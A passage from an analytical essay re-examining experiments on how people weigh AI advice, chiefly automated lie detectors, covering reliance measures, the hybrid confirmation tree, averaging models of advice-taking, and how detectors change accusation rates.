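In practice, people lean heavily towards their own opinion. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, the risk that a defendant is rearrested, and three kinds of online reviews, including Lai and Tan's. On average, judge and machine disagreed in about a third of cases. Judges adopted the machine's opposing verdict in 34 percent of the cases where it was correct and 20 percent of those where it was incorrect. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4, which is weak discrimination, and a c of about 0.6, which is considerable reluctance to switch. The machine was right in roughly 62 percent of the disagreements and judges ended up right in only about half, so on average they would have done better by always adopting the machine's verdict.

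Participants in two other recent experiments followed AI advice more often, but again did little to distinguish correct advice from incorrect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI's suggestions on 122 items where it had low confidence. They adopted 77 percent of the correct suggestions and 61 percent of the incorrect ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that was right in 75 percent of trials gave either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind of input. With separate recommendations, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, up from 67.8) but overrode incorrect advice less often (35.4 percent, down from 43.8). The change helped overall because most of the advice was correct. The gap between how often participants followed correct and incorrect advice barely changed, from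 11.6 to 12.8 points.

### A second person instead of advice

If people use advice poorly, one option is to withhold it. Berger and colleagues favour a procedure called the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and a machine judge the case independently. Their verdict stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who also judges without advice, breaks the tie. This means at least one person has approved every final verdict.

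The same group derived the accuracy of this procedure in a companion work (Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), *The hybrid confirmation tree*). With independent judgments and equally skilled people, it is

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH.

This is the advice-taking formula with pH in place of both HR and 1 − FAR. A tie-breaker who is right 75 percent of the time will side with the machine in 75 percent of the cases where it is right and only 25 percent of those where it is wrong. The tie-breaker therefore discriminates far better than the advised judges Berger and colleagues studied, simply by being good at the task and without thinking about the machine at all.

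To compare the two approaches, Berger and colleagues reused more than 41,000 judgments from 1,229 people in their ten datasets. For each case, they combined the machine's verdict with those of every pair of unaided judges and calculated how often the result was right. The tree was more accurate than advised judges in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. The advantage ranged from almost nothing on beer reviews to 6.65 points on the hotel reviews, and in four datasets the uncertainty interval included zero.

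The difference between tie-breakers and advised judges arose in the disagreements. When the machine was right, tie-breakers sided with it in 71 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for advised judges. When it was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its verdict in 47 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for advised judges. Tie-breakers were still more accurate overall because the machine was right in most disagreements.

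Even so, these averages imply that tie-breakers were right in about 62 percent of disagreements, no more often than if they had always sided with the machine. In the companion work, Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat a majority vote of three people in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and rearrest, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six.

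People tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In five of the six datasets, people agreed more closely with one another than with the machine. A second person is therefore likely to repeat the first person's error in cases where the machine is right.

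### Why tie-breaking is weak for lies

The tree relies on people being good at detecting lies, and most are poor at it. On the hotel reviews, the formula gives an accuracy of 69.6 percent, far below the machine's 87. The accuracy of the recorded judgments is about a point lower than the formula's figure. A tie-breaker with an accuracy of 51 percent will side with the machine about half the time, whether the machine is right or wrong.

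This explains an odd pattern in the results. The tree was 6.65 points more accurate than participants who saw only the label, its largest advantage in any of the ten datasets. But it was 6 points less accurate than participants who also read that the machine was 87 percent accurate, and 4 points less accurate than those who saw the label with a heatmap. On the straight line above, the tree behaves like an undiscerning judge who adopts about half of all opposing advice, compared with the 30 percent implied for participants who saw only the label and the 65 percent for those who knew the machine's accuracy.

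The tree also takes more labor. Judge and machine disagreed on 49 percent of the hotel reviews, the highest rate in the ten datasets, so almost half the reviews needed a second person. If people and machine make independent mistakes, unaided judges would have to be right about 72 percent of the time for the tree to beat a machine that is 87 percent accurate. The tree would also do worse than the machine at the average accuracies from the large literature reviews of human and automated lie detection, which are 54 percent for people and 74 percent for the machine. On the same assumption, the tree would be right 66 percent of the time.

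Better tie-breakers would help. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat advice by 9.7 points when it paired an average judge with a highly accurate tie-breaker, but did worse than advice when the tie-breaker was poor. A hospital can ask a senior doctor to settle disagreements, but a booking site would have trouble finding a similarly skilled judge of fake reviews, since Bond and DePaulo's analysis suggests that groups of judges differ little in their ability to detect lies.

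The operator of the tree can choose the detector's threshold, which could matter when false accusations are especially harmful. If the threshold is so high that the detector never calls anything a lie, both people must agree to make an accusation. If it is so low that the detector calls everything a lie, either person can accuse alone. Thresholds in between allow other compromises between catching liars and sparing honest people. In the six datasets of the companion work, however, the machine alone offered better compromises than the tree.

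### Following too little, or at the wrong times

Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, participants who saw the heatmap relied on the machine too much, because they accepted about three quarters of its wrong labels. Yet they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces such contradictions to the practice of grading each decision by its outcome. A judge has to decide before knowing the outcome, so it can be reasonable to follow a machine that is right 87 percent of the time, even in cases where it turns out to be wrong.

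Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a judge adopts the machine's verdict when the judge's initial verdict was different. The appropriate level is the one a rational decision-maker would choose, knowing how likely the judge and the machine are each to be right given everything visible about the case. Over-reliance means adopting opposing advice more often than this decision-maker would, and under-reliance means adopting it less often.

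A judge can also adopt the right amount of advice in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who must adopt opposing advice as often as the real judge did, but who chooses the cases where it is most likely to help. The gap between an unrestricted rational decision-maker and this restricted one is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted decision-maker and the real judge is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases.

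The heatmap group gives a rough example if we assume, for simplicity, that a rational decision-maker always knows who is right. Out of 100 reviews, this person would adopt the machine's verdict in the 42.5 disagreements where it is correct, keep the judge's verdict in the other 6.6, and be right 93.6 times. The real participants switched to the machine's verdict only about 28 times. They would have been right 79 times if all 28 switches had been correct, but they were right 72.5 times. They lost about 15 percentage points by following the machine too little and between 6 and 7 by following it at the wrong times.

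Guo and colleagues express both losses relative to a rational decision-maker's possible improvement over the better of the two parties alone, which lets them compare experiments. Assuming perfect knowledge of each case gives an upper limit on that improvement, so they repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together and reached the same conclusions.

On the hotel reviews, always following the machine beat even the restricted decision-maker in every group. Participants followed its advice too rarely to match its performance, even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it. A rational decision-maker who had the machine's verdict would have gained only slightly from also seeing the human opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity because the machine was so much better than the people.

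They also found that the heatmap and the statement of accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but that the discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They attribute this difference to the accuracy figure, which they say helped people recognise when the machine was the better guide. This explanation is somewhat puzzling because the figure was the same for every review, so it could not show which labels were wrong. Participants who saw it may have given up their weakest objections and kept the strongest. Chance differences between two groups of 80 people could also have contributed. The effect is modest. If both groups adopted the same amount of advice, discernment accounts for about 3 of the 23.5 points gained with the statement of accuracy.

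An experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) shows the opposite problem. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Persuading these participants to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, whereas persuading participants to trust it more would have helped greatly on the hotel reviews.

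Asking people for a verdict before showing them the algorithm's advice may bring the amount they follow it closer to the right level without helping them choose when to follow it. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the people who predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. This loss can come from misjudging the algorithm or one's own ability, and Guo and colleagues' framework does not yet separate the two.

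## Why judges overrule a machine that says someone is lying

On the hotel reviews, judges followed the detector too rarely but still became much more accurate with its help. Kleinberg and Verschuere found no such benefit in *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (journal version, 2021). Their judges saw a detector's score for every statement and could change it freely, but were no more accurate than people who had never seen a score.

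### From 69 percent back to chance

The statements were the genuine and borrowed plans for the coming week described earlier, and they averaged about 50 words. All the writers knew that human experts and a computer program would assess their text, and they rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

Kleinberg and Verschuere then recruited 586 judges, who each read five statements from the detector's test set. Of the judges, 207 worked unaided, 177 could move the slider freely from the detector's score, and 202 could move it by at most 10 points. The aided judges read that the starting position came from an artificial intelligence program trained on some statements, but nobody told them how accurate it was. Every judge earned £1.25 plus 25 pence for each correct verdict. About three judges in each group rated each statement, and an average rating above 52 out of 100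 counted as an accusation.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lie detection rate | False accusation rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 50% | 24% | 22% | 0.52 |
| Detector alone | 69% | 76% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Judges free to overrule the detector | 51% | 25% | 24% | 0.49 |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% | 0.74 |

The judges who could overrule the detector freely caught a third as many lies as it did. Their results are almost identical to those of the unaided group. They agreed with the detector's verdict on 47 percent of the statements, and so did the judges who had never seen its scores. When they disagreed with it, they were right 51 times and wrong 114 times. (These counts put their accuracy at 49 percent instead of the reported 51, but either figure is chance.)

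Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the damage to truth bias. The free judges tended to move the slider towards "truthful", and they moved it almost twice as far for lies as for truths. But truth bias alone would not have lowered the AUC. If every judge had lowered every score by 15 points, the judge and detector together would have caught fewer lies and accused fewer honest people, but lies would still have tended to score higher than truths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.75. It fell to 0.49, which means the final ratings no longer reflected the detector's ranking of the statements. The judges had replaced its scores with their own lenient and uninformative opinions.

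This also explains why they moved the slider further for lies. The detector gave lies higher scores on average, so a judge who ignored it had to move the slider further to reach a lenient opinion. Unaided judges, who all started at 50, moved the slider by the same amount for lies and truths.

Judges in the group with the 10-point limit could not discard the detector's score, but they were still lenient. They made fewer false accusations and caught fewer lies than the detector alone, while the AUC hardly changed. Raising the detector's threshold would have had much the same effect without any judges. The limit preserved accuracy by restricting the judges' influence. They reversed the detector's verdict on only 51 of 321 statements, and were right on 23 of those.

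The task gave the judges little chance to use what they knew. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped people would notice implausible details, such as the tube journey from Stansted. But every writer described a different private plan, and a stranger can rarely tell whether such a plan is odd for that person. The judges also received no guidance about useful cues, such as a lack of detail. Someone who knows the writer or the event might do better.

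### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If people make the machine's good verdicts worse, an obvious remedy is to show them only the uncertain ones. Unaided people did worse than the detector on the 180 statements it scored as uncertain, but judges who could see its scores might have done better. Kleinberg and Verschuere also report results for the two aided groups and for narrower bands of scores.

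| Detector's score | Statements | Detector alone | Unaided judges | Free to overrule | Limited to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 27 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| 45 to 55 | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

The one apparent success, 60 percent for the free judges in the first row, is based on only 27 statements and has a confidence interval from 39 to 79 percent. In the wider bands, the detector did better than every group of people. A score close to 50 indicates that the detector can get little information from the words in the statement, but a person won't necessarily see more.

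Restricting people to these cases would still limit the harm. The last row and the overall figures imply that the detector was right on about 78 percent of the statements outside the 40-to-60 band. If it had decided those alone and the free judges had decided the other 180, overall accuracy would have been about 65 percent. That is well above the 51 percent the judges reached by reviewing every statement, but below the detector's 69 percent.

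### Does confidence put people off?

The judges in that experiment saw the detector's scores but did not know how accurate it was. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) told judges how accurate their detector was. Kleinberg and Verschuere coauthored the paper, and Loconte also led the review of detector accuracy described earlier.

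This time the 406 statements described past events: an operation, a car accident, or a missed deadline at work. Half contained embedded lies, meaning false details within a partly true story. Participants read why the writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer. They then saw a verdict and gave their own rating on an identical slider, which started at the midpoint. After rescaling, 0 meant certainly deceptive and 100 certainly truthful, the reverse of the earlier experiment's scale.

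The detector was fictitious. For each participant, a program produced verdicts that were right either 54 or 89 percent of the time, and the participant knew which. It also randomly assigned each verdict one of five confidence levels, from "indecisive" (within 10 points of the midpoint) to "very confident" (at least 40 points from it). Each participant judged ten statements. The analysis covers 373 people and excludes 120 others, most of whom had failed an attention check or could not recall the detector's accuracy.

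Participants' ratings differed more from the 89 percent detector's scores when the detector was more confident, the opposite of what Loconte and colleagues had expected. On average, participants rated statements 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector did when it labelled them lies, and 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it labelled them truthful. The largest shifts were away from very confident accusations. The researchers concluded that people reject an AI's judgments more when it is confident, particularly when it accuses someone of lying.

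That would be surprising, because people generally follow advice more willingly when it comes with high confidence, according to the literature summarised in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023). The apparent conflict may come from how Loconte and colleagues measured rejection.

### What simple averaging predicts

Suppose a judge forms an opinion and then averages it with the machine's score, giving the machine a weight w between 0 and 1:

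final rating = w × machine + (1 − w) × own

The distance between the final rating and the machine's score is then

shift = (1 − w) × (own − machine).

Suppose a judge's own rating is 60 and the judge gives the machine a weight of one half. If the machine's score is 40, the final rating is 50, a shift of 10 points. If the machine is much more confident that the statement is a lie and its score is 10, the final rating is 35, a shift of 25 points. The shift more than doubles, although the weight is the same. The more confident score also has more effect, because it leaves the judge thinking the statement is probably a lie. A shift that grows with the machine's confidence is therefore poor evidence that confidence makes judges give the machine less weight.

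This idea can be tested against the shifts that Loconte and colleagues report for each level of confidence. The experiment had no unaided group, so the judges' own ratings also have to be estimated from the data. The predictions below come from fitting one weight and one average "own" rating to each version of the detector, using the middle of each confidence band as the machine's score. Positive shifts are towards "truthful".

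| Detector's verdict | Score | Shift, 54% detector | Predicted | Shift, 89% detector | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 40 | 36 | 26 | 27 |
| Lie, confident | 16 | 27 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 26 | 21 | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| Lie, poorly confident | 36 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Lie, indecisive | 45 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Truth, indecisive | 55 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
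| Truth, poorly confident | 65 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 75 | −10 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Truth, confident | 85 | −12 | −15 | −8 | −8 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | −23 | −21 | −15 | −13 |

The averaging model accounts for about 97 percent of the variation between the ten average shifts for each detector. The fitted weight is 0.37 for the 54 percent detector and 0.56 for the 89 percent one, so people gave more weight to the detector they knew to be better. Both weights are plausible. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fitted a similar model to people's forecasts and estimated weights of 0.55 to 0.65 for two AI advisers and a human expert.

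The fitted "own" ratings are 61 and 66, on the truthful side of the midpoint. This leniency explains why accusations shifted judges' ratings more than "truthful" verdicts did. A judge whose own rating is 65 is 40 points from an average accusation (about 25) but only 10 points from an average "truthful" verdict (about 75). If the judge gives both verdicts the same weight, the accusation will shift the rating much more.

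Adding the shifts to the scores gives the judges' average final ratings, which suggest a different conclusion from the headline finding. As the 89 percent detector's confidence that a statement was a lie increased, the average final rating fell from 53 to 31. Judges were persuaded more by its high-confidence accusations than by its low-confidence ones. With the 54 percent detector, the rating fell only from 51 to about 45, so its confidence made little difference.

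Judges would have had to give the machine much more weight as its confidence rose to keep the shift from growing. A judge whose own rating is 66 and who gives the machine a weight of 0.56 shifts a machine score of 25 by about 18 points. If the machine's score is 5, the judge would have to give it a weight of about 0.70 to keep the shift at 18 points. Loconte and colleagues' prediction was therefore demanding, and its failure shows only that people didn't raise the weight this steeply.

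A single weight for the detector's score is a simplification. Final ratings were about 10 points higher after an indecisive "truthful" verdict than after an indecisive accusation. The averaging model predicts a gap of only 4 to 6 points, so people seem to have responded to the label as well as the score. The 54 percent detector's very confident accusations also produced a slightly larger shift than the model predicts. The average may hide differences between judges. If 56 percent of participants had copied the 89 percent detector and the rest had ignored it, the average shifts would have been the same as if everyone had given it a weight of 0.56. For its very confident accusations, the mean shift was 26 points but the median was 20, which suggests that some people changed their ratings much more than others.

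### Which rejections were mistakes

A judge may be right to move away from a confident score. Half the statements were lies, so when the 54 percent detector labelled a statement a lie, it was right about 54 percent of the time, however confident its score. A judge with no insight of their own should therefore have rated such a statement about 46. When this detector was very confident of a lie, participants moved its score of 5 up by about 40 points to about 45, almost exactly that rating.

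With the 89 percent detector, the same judge should have rated every statement it labelled a lie at about 11. People were too lenient at every confidence level, but their ratings were closest to 11 when the detector's confidence was very high (31). By this measure, they erred most when they disregarded its low-confidence lie labels (53).

The mistake was also understandable. In a well-calibrated detector, scores close to the midpoint are wrong more often, so judges should give them less weight. Here the stated confidence was random, and participants had no reason to suspect that the 89 percent detector's indecisive verdicts were right as often as its very confident ones.

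The fictitious verdicts also had no connection to the wording of the statements. This allowed Loconte and colleagues to vary confidence without changing anything else, but it meant a detailed and convincing story was as likely as a clumsy one to be labelled a lie with high confidence. A real detector's confident verdicts would depend on particular features of the text, some of which a reader might notice too. People may therefore be less resistant to a real detector's lie verdicts than to the invented ones.

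The loss of accuracy is clearer than the effect of confidence. People aided by the 89 percent detector had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. With the 54 percent detector, aided people had an AUC of 0.57 and the detector alone had 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Every participant received information about both accuracy and confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether this information discourages people from blindly following accusations, as Loconte and colleagues suggest.

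Averaging may also help explain why the detector of plans had so little influence. More than half of its scores lay between 40 and 60, on a scale where high scores mean deception. Suppose the detector's score is 60 and the judge's own rating is 25. Even with a weight of 0.37 on the machine, the final rating is 38, and the judge still believes the writer. Scores this close to the middle will rarely change the verdict of a judge who has a firm opinion, even if the judge isn't biased against the detector.

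### Leniency, caution and self-confidence

Averaging describes what judges did but leaves open why their own opinions were lenient and why they gave a good detector so little weight.

Truth bias accounts for the leniency. Participants also shifted confident "truthful" verdicts towards "deceptive", which is why Loconte and colleagues write that they did not find a full truth bias. That shift is compatible with truth bias, because a judge whose own rating is 65 will pull a score of 5 up and a score of 95 down. Participants in both experiments knew that some statements were lies, but this evidently did not make them neutral. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, the deception researcher Timothy Levine recalls early experiments in which a warning about possible deception reduced truth bias without eliminating it.

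Truth bias cannot be the only reason people neglect a detector, because people without that bias neglect detectors too. Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2009), in *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment*, had 167 business students watch ten recorded interviews and decide whether each interviewee had cheated. Unaided students were 51.7 percent accurate and accused about half of the interviewees, as many as were lying. An aid that analysed the interviewees' language was right on six of the ten interviews. Students who used it were 55.1 percent accurate, less than half of the improvement they would have made by always following it, although they had seen an introductory video about how accurate such analysis had been in earlier tests.

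Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to make an accusation because a false one has bad social consequences. This is plausible outside the laboratory, but accusations in these experiments had no consequences. The writers never met the judges, and the judges were not told what would happen to a writer they called a liar. Loconte and colleagues expect that telling them would make them even more reluctant to accept confident accusations. If concern about social consequences affected the existing results, it would have to come from habits the judges formed elsewhere. A direct test would be to tell some judges that an accusation has serious consequences and others that it has none.

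There is better evidence that people overestimate their own skill. After the task, participants compared themselves with the detector on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant equally good and higher numbers meant the participant was better. The average was 6.5 among those whose detector was 54 percent accurate and 6.0 among those whose detector was 89 percent accurate, so even the second group thought they were slightly better than the detector. People who rated themselves more highly tended to move further from the detector's scores, with a correlation of 0.34.

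They answered after the task, however, and people who have just overruled a machine several times may want to justify it. The correlation is also modest, and accounting for these beliefs did not change the effect of the machine's confidence. Belief in one's own skill may help explain who gives the machine little weight, but it does not explain why shifts grew with the machine's confidence, which averaging already explains.

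*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who were more confident in their ability to solve planning problems asked an AI for advice less often. *User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection* found that novices used an early lie detection aid mostly when they were unsure of their own judgment. They improved with its help and would have improved more if they had followed it more. If judges' opinions are close to guesses, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they need help.

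Lack of information about the detector is the easiest cause to remedy. People gave the detector with 89 percent accuracy more weight than the one with 54 percent, whereas the judges of plans, who knew nothing about their detector's accuracy, gave it hardly any. Lai and Tan's results with stated accuracy suggest the same. The two experiments by Loconte, Kleinberg and Verschuere used different statements and sliders, so they can only be compared roughly. Accuracy figures cannot solve the whole problem, because people who knew that their detector was 89 percent accurate still gave almost half the weight to their own opinion.

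Another remedy is to involve judges in producing the advice. In some versions of the 2009 experiment, students first answered questions about their impressions of the interviewee, which the aid used in its recommendation. Jensen and colleagues found that students then agreed with the recommendation more often, and suggest that people may feel some ownership of advice based on their own observations. But a recommendation based partly on a person's impressions will tend to match that person's judgment anyway. The students' accuracy did not rise with the combined aid; it was 55.2 percent, practically the same as with language analysis alone. *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment* (Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins, 2011), a longer report on this line of work, also found more acceptance and no gain in accuracy.

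### Police officers and polygraph examiners

There is only weak evidence that professionals have better reasons to overrule a machine, although they have more experience and some of them may notice things that students and online workers miss. Loconte and colleagues cite an experiment with interview transcripts in which expert judges were 59.4 percent accurate and untrained judges 54.7 percent, while automated classifiers reached 69.4 to 77.3 percent. Experts like these would still be more accurate if they gave a classifier more weight than their own opinion.

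Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, compared students with law enforcement professionals. Both groups watched recorded interviews in which the speakers had a lot at stake, and could use a computer aid. Based on a theory about decision aids, the researchers expected experienced users to benefit more. Both groups became more accurate with the aid, but the professionals gained no more than the students. Both groups frequently discounted the aid's recommendations, and the professionals relied on it less than the students did. When the aid contradicted them, the professionals often did not open its explanation.

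Ignoring the aid's explanation is hard to justify, even for an expert, because without it the expert knows only that the aid disagrees. An officer who reads the aid's reasons may find a mistake in them or something worth reconsidering.

Professionals may also take contradiction personally. Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013), in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, recruited 134 members of the American Polygraph Association and 44 staff of Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Each expert judged whether somebody was lying, and a computer system immediately contradicted them. Some had first completed a self-affirmation exercise, which strengthens a person's sense of worth in an area unrelated to the task. Earlier research had found that such exercises make people less defensive about unwelcome information.

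The exercise made the experts more objective about the system but no more accurate. Elkins and colleagues conclude that experts feel threatened when an advanced system contradicts their judgment. Their greater objectivity after the exercise supports this, because an exercise that relieves a threat should have little effect on people who don't feel threatened.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is less informative than it seems, because a system that contradicts every judgment is right only when the expert is wrong. If experts are right about half the time, so is the system, and an expert who becomes more willing to follow it will abandon about as many right verdicts as wrong ones. A fairer test of whether less defensive experts make better decisions would use a system that is more accurate than they are and contradicts them only when its own analysis differs.

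Both experiments with professionals are more than ten years old, and their aids predate modern language models. They also don't show which verdicts professionals resist. The laypeople in the newer experiments tended to believe the writer, so they disagreed with the machine mainly when it classified a statement as a lie. Some studies of police officers have found a bias towards disbelief instead. If officers also average the machine's score with their own opinion, suspicious officers should shift their judgments most when the machine indicates that someone is telling the truth.

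## What access to a lie detector does to the rate of accusations

In the slider experiments, where judges softened the machine's accusations, writers faced no consequences when judges disbelieved them. Outside the laboratory, people called liars can lose jobs or friends, so it matters how many accusations people make and how many are made against honest people. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) made accusations cost the accused money and counted them with and without a detector.

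### One statement each

The statements came from participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant described a real plan for the coming weekend and then, without warning, had to write a false statement presenting another participant's plan as their own. After discarding unusable texts, the researchers had 1,536 statements, which they used to train and test a detector based on BERT, an open language model from Google. The detector correctly classified 66.9 percent of statements outside its training data. It also made many accusations, labelling 64 percent of statements as lies.

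Von Schenk and colleagues then recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. The judges earned 50 pence for a correct verdict. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation would reduce the writer's pay. The writers' instructions appear in an earlier working paper, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023). According to these instructions, writers received a £2 bonus if they were believed and had a 50 percent chance of receiving it if they were not, so an accusation cost the writer £1 on average, whether or not it was justified.

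Chance assigned each judge to one of four groups of 510:

- The first group had no detector and did not know that one existed.
- The second always saw the detector's verdict, "true statement" or "false statement".
- The third could buy the verdict for 5 pence.
- The fourth received the same offer, but anyone who accepted it learned that the verdict was unavailable and got the money back.

All groups except the first read that the detector did better than people on average. Nobody learned its exact accuracy.

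### More accusations and more false accusations

Unaided judges accused 19.2 percent of authors. The accusation rate was 30.4 percent among judges who always saw the verdict, 31.8 percent among those who could buy it, and 23.1 percent among those whose requests for it were blocked. The increase could be good or bad, depending on whether the additional people accused were lying.

The published figures are enough to calculate the lie detection and false accusation rates. In the group without a detector, 19.2 percent of the 510 judges made an accusation, for a total of 98. Of these accusations, 40.8 percent were correct, so 40 were against liars and 58 were against truthful authors. Each group had 255 lies and 255 truths, so the lie detection rate was 40/255, or 16 percent, and the false accusation rate was 58/255, or 23 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows.

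| Group | Accusation rate | Lie detection rate | False accusation rate | Accuracy of accusations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 16% | 23% | 41% | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 37% | 24% | 61% | 56% |
| Verdict on request | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% | 51% |
| Request blocked | 23% | 22% | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Detector alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 63% | 67% |

Judges who always saw the verdict made 57 more accusations than unaided judges, accusing 54 more liars and 3 more truthful authors. Judges who could buy the verdict made 64 more accusations than unaided judges, accusing 43 more liars and 21 more truthful authors. This is weak evidence that showing the verdict to everyone works better than offering it for sale, because the difference between the two groups' false accusation rates, 24 percent when the verdict was always shown and 31 percent when it was for sale,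 is not statistically significant. If the two arrangements had the same effect, a gap this large would still occur about 7 times in 100.

The detector made people accuse more, but accusations were also somewhat more often correct in both groups with access to it than in the group without it (fifth column of the table). This is hard to reconcile with the word "careless" in the headline of a news release about the experiment, *Lie-detection AI could provoke people into making careless accusations, researchers warn* (2024).

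### The people who asked

About a third of judges asked for the verdict when they could (31.4 percent in the group that received it and 32.2 percent in the blocked group). Those who asked for the verdict and received it usually followed it, accusing the author in 85 percent of cases after "lie" and 6 percent after "truth". Judges who saw the verdict without asking accused the author in 40 percent of cases after "lie" and 13 percent after "truth".

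People who pay for a lie detector may be suspicious people who would have made more accusations anyway. But askers in the blocked group, who got no verdict, accused only 28 percent of authors, while askers who got the verdict accused 58 percent. Since chance alone decided which askers were refused, the verdict itself must account for most of this 30-point gap. The blocked group's overall accusation rate was also not significantly higher than that of unaided judges, so merely knowing about a detector is unlikely to have a large effect.

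Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from the blocked group that askers are not inherently more prone to accuse, which goes a little further than the evidence. Askers who were refused accused 28 percent of authors, while people who did not ask accused 21 percent (p = 0.07). The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of about 15 points. They do rule out suspicious personalities as the explanation for the 58 percent accusation rate.

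Askers who were refused the verdict caught 25 percent of lies and accused 31 percent of truthful authors. Of the 160 askers who got the verdict, 93 made an accusation and 93 judged correctly. These totals can only be equal if the judges accused half of the truthful authors and believed the other half. They caught about two thirds of the lies, assuming that half of the statements they read were lies. Both rates are fairly close to the detector's own, as one would expect of people who mostly followed its verdict.

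An earlier experiment by the same team had similar results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, each judge read four statements, and 33 percent of judges asked for the detector's advice. Among those who asked, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points and undetected lies fell by 36. In the later experiment, the rise was about 19 points and the fall about 41.

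The verdict cost 5 pence and a correct answer earned 50 pence, so the verdict had to raise a judge's chance of being right by 10 percentage points to pay for itself. Judges who asked for it and received it were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who asked and were refused, so buyers roughly broke even. They would probably have made a profit if they had always followed the verdict.

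Judges were more likely to ask for the detector's prediction if they thought the detector was better than the average person, better than themselves, or unlikely to make false accusations. The effects were small. Judges who rated the detector one standard deviation higher relative to the average person were 6.5 percentage points more likely to ask. Beliefs about the detector's absolute accuracy made no significant difference. Von Schenk and colleagues explain this by saying that people who rated the detector highly also believed they could outperform it. But on the scale they describe, the correlation they cite implies the opposite, that people who thought the detector accurate tended to think it better than themselves.

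### Did everybody else ignore the verdict?

When judges always saw the detector's verdict, 87 percent agreed with "truth" and only 40 percent agreed with "lie". Von Schenk and colleagues infer that people follow a detector more readily when they don't have to accuse anyone. But unaided judges already believed 81 percent of authors, so they would have agreed with most "truth" verdicts without seeing them.

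As with the hotel reviews, it is better to ask how many people changed their minds. If judges' own opinions were unrelated to the detector's verdict, 81 percent of those who saw "lie" would otherwise have believed the author, and 19 percent of those who saw "truth" would otherwise have accused the author. Accusations rose from 19 to 40 percent after "lie", so about a quarter of the would-be believers switched. Accusations fell from 19 to 13 percent after "truth", so about a third of the would-be accusers switched, though this estimate is rough because it rests on a difference of 6 points. For people who had asked for the verdict, the same calculation, using those whose requests were refused as the comparison group, gives 79 percent switching after "lie" and 80 percent after "truth".

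People who asked for the verdict treated it very differently from people who were shown it without asking, but neither group seems to have distinguished much between accusing and exonerating verdicts.

Von Schenk and colleagues propose a simple explanation. The always-shown group must also have contained a third or so who would have asked. If they followed the verdict as askers do, and everybody else ignored it completely, the group's accusation rate should be a mixture:

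accusation rate = 0.31 × rate of askers + 0.69 × rate of unaided judges.

After a "lie" verdict, for example, this gives 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 19, or about 40 percent, which matches the observed rate. The table compares the mixture's other predictions with the results. The first column of predictions uses the unaided group's actual accusation rates, 16 percent for lies and 23 percent for truths. The second assumes that people who ignore the detector accuse 19 percent of liars and 19 percent of truthful authors.

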